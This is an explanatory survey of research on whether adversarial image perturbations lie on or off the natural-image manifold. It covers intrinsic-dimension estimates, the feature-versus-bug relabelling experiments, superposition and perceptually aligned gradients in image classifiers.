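# Do adversarial examples lie on the manifold of natural images, and can generative models reproduce or undo them?

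## Adversarial examples, the image manifold and generative models

An adversarial example is an input, here an image, that someone has altered, without changing its true label, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration is usually too slight for people to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after producing such images for every sample they tried, on several neural networks.

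The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007. On the scale used by their classifier, Google's GoogLeNet, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet correctly labelled the original a panda but labelled the altered version a gibbon (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). Its confidence in the gibbon label was 99.3% (*Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Examples*, 2015).

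The altered panda looks the same as the original to a person, which can suggest that the two images are also mathematically alike. On this reasoning, natural images fill only a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the altered panda must lie on or next to that surface because it looks like a natural image. *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Examples* treats adversarial examples this way, as extra points close to the originals "on manifolds", and uses them in training to fill the gaps between samples.

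Other researchers assume the opposite. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) builds a detector on the premise that adversarial images lie off the manifold, since a perturbation that changes nothing meaningful in the picture must push it off. Wiyatno and colleagues mention the same idea as one explanation of why the attacks work. But Serban, Poll and Visser reviewed the literature in *Adversarial Examples* (2018) and concluded that nobody had yet shown that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from treating "looks natural", "near the manifold" and "on the manifold" as the same thing.

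### Perturbations and how attackers find them

An image x is a list of D pixel values. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the format of the common test set CIFAR-10, has D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072. An adversarial example is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation added to the original image. The L2 size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L∞ size is the largest change to any pixel value. The two sizes can differ a lot. The panda's perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.007, but GoogLeNet takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, about 150,000 values, and moving all of them by 0.007 gives an L2 size of about 2.7.

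Szegedy and colleagues searched for the δ of smallest L2 length that would produce a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much cheaper method, a single step in which every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Most later work uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) traces to the paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. As *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) sets it out, PGD takes many small steps of this kind, and after each one moves the image back inside the permitted distance from x if it has strayed outside:

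xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J) )

Here J is the classifier's error on the true label, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the image to the permitted region.

That projection is onto a ball around x and does not involve the manifold. PGD can move in all D directions of pixel space, whether or not a camera could have taken the resulting image. An ordinary adversarial example comes from this kind of search. An on-manifold adversarial example must also stay on the image manifold (the true one or one that a model has learned) and keep its true label, while the classifier still gets it wrong.

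### The manifold hypothesis

An array of 3072 random pixel values almost always looks like static, so photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrays. The manifold hypothesis, as stated in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025), is that high-dimensional data often lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. The usual analogy is a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. The room has three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on the sheet.

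The ambient dimension D is the number of pixel values, and the intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent ways to move along the surface, such as tilting a handwritten digit or shifting it sideways. At each point x of the surface, the tangent space is the flat d-dimensional space that touches the surface there, and the normal directions are the D − d remaining directions at right angles to it. Any perturbation δ therefore splits into a tangent component and a normal component, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to the squared length of δ.

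A single smooth surface is probably too simple a model of natural images. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) cites evidence that each class of images has its own low dimension, and models the data as a union of manifolds. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) gives every image its own local dimension, roughly the smallest number of variables needed to describe it. Estimates of this dimension from the image generator Stable Diffusion ranked images in close agreement with how complicated they look.

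"Manifold" can also mean the region that a class's activations occupy inside a classifier. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, found that some adversarial examples stay close to the region of their correct class even in the last hidden layer. This result doesn't establish where the images lie in pixel space.

### How many dimensions images have

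Most methods for estimating d measure how quickly a neighbourhood fills up. On a flat surface the number of data points within distance r of a given image grows as r to the power d. Take the radius that encloses 10 neighbours and widen it until it encloses 20. If d is 10, the radius has to grow by about 7%; if d is 100, by only 0.7%. The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel, which Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux count among the most influential, applies this idea to the K nearest neighbours of an image:

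d̂ = [ (1/K) Σ log(R / rᵢ) ]⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour and R the distance to the K-th. The average over many images gives the figure for the whole set.

The best-known estimates for images come from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), which used this estimator. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) restates them as 7–13 for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), 13–26 for CIFAR-10 and 26–43 for ImageNet. These dimensions are all far smaller than the number of pixel values in each image.

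These estimates are probably too low. The estimator assumes that the surface is flat across the neighbourhood, so it needs close neighbours, and on a high-dimensional surface it needs a great many of them. A fixed set of images cannot supply enough neighbours that are close enough, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux report that estimators of this family underestimate the dimension as d rises. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, tested this on artificial images of known dimension. For images of squares with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, the nearest-neighbour estimator returned 38 or 34, depending on how many neighbours it used.

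Their own method gave 100 on the same images. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They make many copies of an image, add a little noise to each, and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to make it more probable. Very close to the manifold, these directions point straight back to it, so they are normal to it. Subtracting the number of independent directions from D gives d. On MNIST, this gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas nearest neighbours gave 13 or 14 for the whole set.

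These estimates differ tenfold for the simplest image set in the field. Stanczuk and colleagues defend the high figure with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. The rebuilt digits kept improving steeply well past 14 code values, and the gains tailed off at about the team's estimated dimension. But *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects studies in which codes of only 5 to 10 values rebuilt the digits well. These findings can both be right, because the answer depends on how much error is acceptable. A digit varies in a few large ways and many small ones, and researchers have to decide how small a variation must be to count as noise. Stanczuk and colleagues also take the largest estimate over the images of each digit, which raises their figures.

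Estimates for colour photographs vary less, but still widely. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* compares estimators on CIFAR-10 birds, and their estimates of intrinsic dimension range from 16 to 34. On ImageNet koalas, two versions of one estimator gave 25 and 45, and both gave 70 or slightly more after the images were adjusted for contrast.

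### Generative models as a stand-in for the manifold

No one has an equation for the manifold of natural images, so researchers mostly use a generative model as a stand-in for it when they test whether an image lies on it. A generative model learns from a set of images to produce new ones like them.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into a latent code, usually a short vector, and a decoder, which turns a latent code into an image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which also turns latent codes into images and is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real images. The range of a decoder or generator G is the set of all images it can output. If the latent code has k numbers, the range has at most k dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* uses this upper bound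 to check dimension estimators on GAN images.

A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a given image requires a search, called inversion, which starts from some code z and adjusts it until G(z) stops getting closer to the image. The resulting G(z) is called a reconstruction, as is the output of a VAE when it encodes and decodes an image. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) maps images into the latent space and back, and looks for misclassified images by changing the code instead of the pixels.

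*On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, 2025) describes diffusion models as adding larger and larger amounts of random noise to data and learning to reverse the process. To produce an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. That starting noise normally has as many values as whatever the model is generating, so no short code limits the dimension of the output, and "range" is a less useful idea here than for a VAE or a GAN. Instead, a diffusion model provides a direction in which to change a slightly noisy image to make it more probable.

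A generative model's range can differ from the manifold in two ways. It may miss real images, such as an unusual photograph that a GAN cannot reproduce, and it may include outputs that no one would take for a photograph. Some unaltered test images also lie outside the range, so a finding that an adversarial image lies outside it needs a comparison with those test images.

### Why "near the manifold" is true by construction

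Suppose x lies on the manifold M. The distance from x + δ to M is the distance to the closest point of M. Since x is itself a point of M, the closest one can be no farther away than x is:

dist(x + δ, M) ≤ ‖(x + δ) − x‖ = ‖δ‖

If x lies on the manifold, the adversarial image x + δ is at most a distance ‖δ‖ from the manifold, and the attacker has kept ‖δ‖ small. This follows from the definition of distance, so no experiment could overturn it. If x is instead a distance e from the manifold, the bound becomes e + ‖δ‖.

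The bound also holds for random noise, so nearness explains little. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of altered digit on a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Adversarial perturbations with a typical change of 0.058 per pixel (a length of about 1.6) made it misclassify every image, while larger random noise, with a typical change of 0.1 per pixel (a length of about 2.8), produced an error rate of 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the difference to direction, because random noise has, on average, no component along any particular direction, while an attacker aligns δ with one to which the classifier is sensitive.

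The remaining questions are which way δ points relative to the surface and whether x + δ lies on it. To interpret a measured direction, we need to know which directions would be likely by chance.

Take an image of CIFAR-10 size, D = 3072, and suppose that the manifold has d = 30 dimensions. Let δ be a random vector of length 1.08, with pixel values running from 0 to 1; that is a typical change of about five of the 255 brightness steps. Rotate the coordinate axes so that the first 30 run along the manifold and the other 3042 are normal to it. A random vector favours no axis, so on average each carries 1/3072 of its squared length, and the 30 tangent axes together carry

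d/D = 30/3072 ≈ 1%

The tangent component is then 1.08 × √(30/3072) ≈ 0.11 long, and the normal component about 1.07. In most draws, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the squared length lies along the manifold. If the manifold is nearly flat over such short distances, the noisy image is about 1.07 away from it, almost as far as the bound allows.

A study could thus report that 99% of an adversarial perturbation's squared length is normal to the manifold when the same is true of random noise. Studies should therefore compare the tangent share with d/D, the share expected from random noise. A tangent share well above d/D would mean that the perturbation is more aligned with the manifold than random noise is, and a share well below it would mean that it is less aligned.

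Any uncertainty about d carries over to the baseline. The table uses the lower and higher estimates above, with ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Image set | D | Lower estimates of d | d/D | Higher estimates of d | d/D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 0.9–1.7% | 66–152, by digit | 8–19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 0.4–0.8% | 34 (birds) | 1.1% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 0.02–0.03% | 72 (koalas, contrast adjusted) | 0.05% |

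On MNIST, if a tenth of a perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold, that share is at least six times the chance level when d is 13 or less, but about half the chance level when d is 152. It is therefore safest to compare the tangent share with d/D for the same tangent space used to measure it.

### Three claims that sound alike

It is now possible to pull apart what people mean when they say that the altered panda belongs with natural images.

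They may mean that the two pictures look alike, which is a claim about human eyesight. People cannot see a normal component of length 1.07 when it is spread over 3072 pixel values, so their failure to notice it is no evidence that it is zero. Conversely, brightening a whole CIFAR-10 photograph by a tenth of the scale moves it about 5.5 units, five times as far as the random δ above, yet the result is still an ordinary photograph.

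They may mean that the adversarial image is close to the manifold, which the bound already guarantees.

They may instead mean that x + δ lies on the manifold. This is the substantive claim, and where researchers have built the manifold themselves and can check, ordinary perturbations leave it. Taken literally, the claim is too strict even for photographs, because a surface with fewer than D dimensions has no thickness, and rounding pixel values to 8 bits is enough to move an image off it. A workable version is that x + δ is no farther from the surface than unaltered images usually are.

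A search for adversarial examples on the manifold can also change what an image shows, for example from a 3 to an 8, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used images from a fully known generative process, so it could search the latent codes and check the true label. The errors it found this way looked ambiguous to people, and whether such images count as adversarial examples depends on who or what decides their labels.

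### Two senses of "recover"

Generative models bring in a second ambiguity. When a model is given x + δ, "recovering" the image can mean reproducing x + δ, perturbation included, so that the classifier is still wrong, or returning the clean x, so that the classifier is right again. A single output cannot do both. Recovering the clean image before classification is called purification. Diffusion models are good at it, though less so against an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence).

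If the model reproduces x + δ faithfully, then x + δ lies in or very near the model's range, whereas if it returns x, this suggests that δ pointed out of that range.

Both inferences need a control. An autoencoder whose code is as long as the image can copy any input, so reproducing an adversarial image is informative only if the same model fails to reproduce random noise with the same norm as δ. A VAE that blurs everything will remove δ along with fine detail such as whiskers and grass, so removing δ is informative only if natural detail of similar size survives. An attacker may also target the reconstruction itself. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) applies the usual attack to the generative model instead of a classifier. After such an attack, a bad reconstruction may reflect an error in the encoder rather than where the image lies relative to the manifold.

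## Experiments on what adversarial and natural images have in common

An adversarial image resembles natural images because it still contains the original photograph. It is harder to tell whether the perturbation itself resembles anything in natural images. The panda's perturbation looks like static, yet it led GoogLeNet to one particular wrong label, gibbon. The static may contain a faint pattern that also appears in real photographs of gibbons, or it may have no significance outside GoogLeNet.

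In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. If perturbations towards "cat" contain something that real cat images also have, the new network should learn to recognise real cats.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

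E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this stays true when an attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for each image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting an image's label but can lose that usefulness when the image is adversarially perturbed. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a classifier from using such features, because it rewards only accuracy on unaltered images.

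The experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps.

1. The team trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. For each training image they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that would make the network choose that class. The L2 size was at most 0.5, a typical change of a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.
3. They relabelled each perturbed image with its target class.
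4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". To a person, all the labels in the second version are wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
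| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet column, which uses perturbations of length up to 3, is harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories grouped into its nine broad classes. If the test images keep those proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

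The fixed version is the stricter test because the visible content misleads the new network. A network that learned to label bird-shaped objects "cat" would fit the training set well but misclassify real birds. On clean test images, the new network matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. The clean test images contain no perturbations, so what it had learned to associate with "cat" must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

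Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. Perturbations this small rarely change such a network's prediction, so they should contain little that is typical of the target class. The network trained on the resulting images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Because the perturbations contained nothing useful, it had learned to assign the shifted labels to the visible objects.

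### Leaked features and copied networks

A small perturbation could also teach a network about perfectly robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and is robust because an attacker can change it by only 0.1. If the images are labelled at random, the feature is initially unrelated to the labels, but the attack shifts it towards each image's label. Images labelled "cat" then have values of 1.1 or −0.9, and images labelled "dog" have values of 0.9 or −1.1. The averages are +0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog", and a network can learn from that difference.

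Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters by training a linear classifier on only ten features from a robust linear model. Trained on the random-label images, the classifier reached 23.5% on the clean CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a more complex model might extract more. Trained on the fixed-label images, the classifier reached only 6.81%, below chance, so the 43.7% is the more reliable evidence for non-robust features.

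Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network might be learning to copy the old one, since the labels record the old network's behaviour. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If it is copying features, they argue, that is what they originally claimed. Copied features would be useless on natural images if the original features were.

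The reply makes a convincing case that shared patterns exist, but how much of them a network learns depends on its design. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images with perturbations computed for a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This supports their view that adversarial examples tend to transfer, or fool networks other than the one they were made for, because networks trained on similar data come to use similar non-robust features.

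### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

If transfer comes from shared features, an adversarial example that doesn't transfer should have nothing to teach. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such examples. He trained one target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, all ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class)

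where L is a network's error on the stated label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one.

With an L2 limit of 2.5, the attack fooled f 99.3% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows his results alongside the original ones.

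| Perturbations | Size limit | Match with true labels | Match with shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD on a standard network | L2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD on a robust network | L2, 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, PGD | L2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring | L2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
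| Nakkiran, non-transferring | L∞, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring images learned almost nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran concludes that adversarial examples can be either features or "bugs" (quirks of one classifier), depending on how the attacker searches for them.

However, the second term in his construction rewards any change that raises the other networks' confidence in the true class. A perturbation of a dog image may therefore add evidence of dog, and the limit of 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, leaves room for a lot of it. The retraining test cannot distinguish a perturbation with no features of the target class from one in which features of the true class outweigh those of the target class.

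Nakkiran's second example doesn't have this problem. He generated CIFAR-sized images that were all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1, added random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and gave about 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. He then trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. But a perturbation of only 0.01 per pixel changed the network's answer on almost every test image. The data contain no fragile pattern to learn, so the weakness must come from how the network fitted the mislabelled images. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

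Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing classifiers' quirks will therefore not get rid of adversarial examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's images fit their account of transfer, since the images don't transfer between classifiers and classifiers trained on them don't learn to classify natural images.

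"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" has weaker evidence for its claim that networks prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones. On the paper's own fixed-label set, the new network did match the true labels more often than the shifted ones. But in Nakkiran's rerun with ordinary L∞ perturbations, it matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted labels 40.4%, so the visible objects had the stronger influence. The non-robust features were still present, since 23.7% is more than twice chance.

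### The same features in other learning tasks

A pattern that helps a network sort images into ten classes may be useless for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compare such patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training images to make a network link it to a label. They argue that a truly useful feature should help in many kinds of learning.

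They used a second kind of training set from Ilyas and colleagues. To make each example, the researcher adjusts an image x₀ until it produces the same activations in a classifier's last hidden layer as an unrelated image x, then gives it x's label. With an ordinary classifier, the adjusted image still looks like x₀, and Ilyas and colleagues call the collection a non-robust dataset. With an adversarially trained classifier, the adjusted image contains visible features of x, and the collection is a robust dataset. Ordinary training on the non-robust dataset gave them 87.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

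Li and colleagues trained networks on both datasets in four ways: ordinary classification and three methods that use no labels. Of these three, contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of one image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and the last trains a diffusion model. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal codes and compared its accuracy with the accuracy obtained from natural images under the same method.

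On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the natural accuracy under every method, whereas the non-robust features fell to 31% under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, the non-robust features kept 65% under ordinary classification but only 14% with a diffusion model, while the robust features kept 88% and 86%, respectively. Non-robust features taken from the label-free networks also failed to carry over to other methods, so the problem isn't limited to features from a classifier.

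Adversarial examples showed the same limits. They transferred well between different architectures trained as classifiers, but poorly between two networks of the same architecture trained in different ways.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features. Their experiments show that these features are narrow, but the comparison with backdoors goes too far. Someone has to plant a backdoor, whereas a network trained on non-robust features can classify unaltered photographs, so the patterns it learned must already be in them.

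The way the non-robust images are made also helps explain the low scores. Each looks like x₀ but has the label of x. A network trained without labels is likely to encode x₀, which fills the picture, and lose the faint pattern from x. The linear classifier then receives codes that describe x₀ rather than x. We would therefore expect low scores if the patterns were real but made up very little of the image.

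Li and colleagues also tested the claim that ordinary training on a robust dataset is enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that such training gave 21.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 size of 0.5. Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks, AutoAttack, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. They found robust accuracy of 12.4% at best for ordinary classification and close to zero for contrastive learning, which they take as a sign that the weakness doesn't come from the data alone.

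### Superposition

A more recent proposal explains how a perturbation could draw on genuine features and still look like noise. A neural network layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can store far more than n features if each one occurs rarely and their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also faintly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

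Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose that a "gibbon" feature overlaps with m other features by amounts ε₁ to εₘ. If the attacker raises those features by δ₁ to δₘ, the gibbon feature rises by

δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

If 100 such features each have an overlap of 0.1 and are each nudged by 0.05, each adds only 0.005, but the total is 0.5. The nudged features don't have to be related to gibbons or to one another, so their sum can look like noise. The attacker can repeat this at each layer.

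Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rarely each feature occurred. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability increased with superposition, apart from a dip where features paired off in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features.

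Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. To measure superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a short list of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis think lower error probably means less superposition, but they cannot check this directly. If it does, the result agrees with those from the small networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links adversarial attacks to superposition.

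They also counted the features that clean and adversarial images activate in the last stage of ResNet18. Clean images activated 126 on average and PGD images activated 351, while images from the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues activated 128. Natural images also activate the features found in PGD images, but far fewer of them at a time. These counts describe the network's activations and don't measure an image's distance from the manifold in pixel space.

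Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They did not retrain a network on perturbed images from networks with more or less superposition, which would test this interpretation.

### What people can guess

If perturbations contain patterns that also occur in natural images, people might be able to detect some of those patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would most likely give to an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

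This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the participants chose from supplied labels. Someone who has to choose between "school bus" and "teapot" may pick "school bus" for a patch of black and yellow stripes, even though they would never have called it a bus unprompted. Guessing what a computer would answer is also a different task from saying what is in the picture.

An attacker who can make large enough perturbations can visibly draw the target class in the image, and it would then be no surprise if people and machines agreed on the label. Results from human subjects are therefore relevant to ordinary adversarial examples only if the perturbations are about as faint as those in the relabelling experiment, where pixels typically changed by around two brightness steps.

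### Why perturbations against robust networks look like the target class

With adversarially trained networks, people can see the pattern without a forced-choice test. Changing an image step by step to raise such a network's score for "dog" produces something that looks like parts of a dog. The steps follow the network's gradient, which gives how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradient highlights the outlines and parts that people would also use. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

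Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this in terms of the manifold. They add random noise u to an image x and split it into a tangent and a normal component. A network's score f is off-manifold robust, to a degree ρ, if the normal component alone causes at most a fraction ρ of the squared change that the whole noise vector causes:

E[ (f(x + u_normal) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ

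For very small noise, this is equivalent to a statement about the gradient g. A small step u changes the score by about g · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖². With the normal component alone, only the normal part of the gradient counts, and the average is σ²‖g_normal‖². The ratio is therefore

‖g_normal‖² / ‖g‖²

which is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If ρ is 0.1, at least 90% of it runs along the manifold. An attacker who follows such a gradient changes the image mostly in ways in which natural images also vary, so the changes look like parts of the target class.

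The equivalence follows from the definitions and would hold for any smooth function. What needs explaining is why adversarial training should make a network less sensitive in normal directions, since the attacker it trains against can move in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue from a simpler method that penalises the squared length of the gradient:

classification error + λ‖g_tangent‖² + λ‖g_normal‖²

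The network needs some sensitivity to changes along the manifold, because cats and dogs differ in those directions. Reducing the tangent term therefore eventually lowers accuracy. The training images all lie on the manifold, so the network can reduce the normal term without misclassifying any of them.

The result is exact for a linear classifier. Penalising the size of its weights makes the weight vector a weighted sum of the training images. If those images all lie in a flat subspace, so does the weight vector, and a perturbation at right angles to the subspace has no effect. Srinivas and colleagues have no comparable proof for deep networks and rely on experiments instead.

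They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths, estimated the image manifold's tangent space with an autoencoder, and measured how far random noise of a fixed size moved the output. With little or no robustness training, noise off the manifold moved the output more than noise along it. As the training grew stronger, the effect of off-manifold noise fell while the effect of noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant, until noise along the manifold had the larger effect. Under still stronger training, the networks became insensitive to noise along the manifold too, and their accuracy dropped steeply.

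These curves are consistent with the explanation but don't show that robust gradients lie mostly along the manifold. If both kinds of noise have the same length, the curves cross when the tangent share of the gradient equals the d/D baseline, which is about 1% for a 30-dimensional CIFAR-10 manifold. For half of the gradient to lie along such a manifold, the squared reaction to tangent noise would have to be about 100 times the squared reaction to normal noise.

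In their second test, Srinivas and colleagues compared the classifiers' gradients with the score computed from existing diffusion models, which is the direction that makes an image more probable. They measured the resemblance with LPIPS, which estimates how alike two pictures look to people. On CIFAR-10, the resemblance grew with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined. It also grew with robustness on ImageNet, and on a version with 64 × 64 pixel images it again declined for the most robust networks.

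A classifier and a generative model arrived at similar-looking directions, which is striking because they were trained for different purposes. But LPIPS measures visual resemblance, and two directions can look alike without having a small angle between them. It is also uncertain how well the score indicates the tangent space. For slightly noisy images, the score points straight back to the manifold, as in the dimension estimates of Stanczuk and colleagues. For an image already on the manifold, there is no offset to correct, so the score can point along the surface. Both descriptions are accurate only for very small noise, and Srinivas and colleagues used much higher levels, 0.5 and 1.2. Because nobody has an ideal classifier, they treat the score as a stand-in for its gradients.

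They add that such an ideal classifier would ignore some of the variation along the manifold. Photographs of cats and dogs vary in their backgrounds, for example, but if the background is unrelated to the label, the ideal classifier's gradient is zero there. To test this, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. Robust gradients may therefore point only along the directions on the manifold that separate the classes.

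### A predictive pattern need not lie on the manifold

The relabelling experiment shows that adversarial perturbations contain something that natural images also contain, but it doesn't establish that adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Nakkiran draws the gradient with a feature component on the manifold and a random component off it. He uses the drawing to illustrate an idea and didn't measure either component.

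An invented example shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an image has just three numbers (a, b, c). Every cat has a = 1 and b = 0.1, and every dog has a = −1 and b = −0.1, while c is the lighting and can take any value. The manifold is two parallel lines, one per class. The number a is a robust feature, but b is non-robust because an attacker who can move 0.2 units can change a cat's b to a dog's.

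Suppose the relabelling experiment is run with random targets on a classifier that relies on b. A cat with the target "dog" moves from (1, 0.1, c) to (1, −0.1, c), and a dog with the target "cat" moves from (−1, −0.1, c) to (−1, 0.1, c). In the new training set, a is unrelated to the label, while b predicts it perfectly. A new network that learns to use b will classify every clean image correctly.

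The experiment succeeds completely, although every perturbation is at right angles to the manifold. The altered images lie 0.2 units from it, as far away as the bound allows. They combine a cat's a with a dog's b, which no natural image does, because b = −0.1 occurs in natural images only with a = −1.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general case in which the two classes are clouds of points with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier labels a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance in each direction, so a small difference between the classes gets a lot of weight if images hardly vary in that direction. These low-variance directions are nearly perpendicular to the data, and a short step along them is enough to change the label. Training the classifier against an attacker reduced the weight it gave these directions, and its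 gradient could align better with the line between the two class means.

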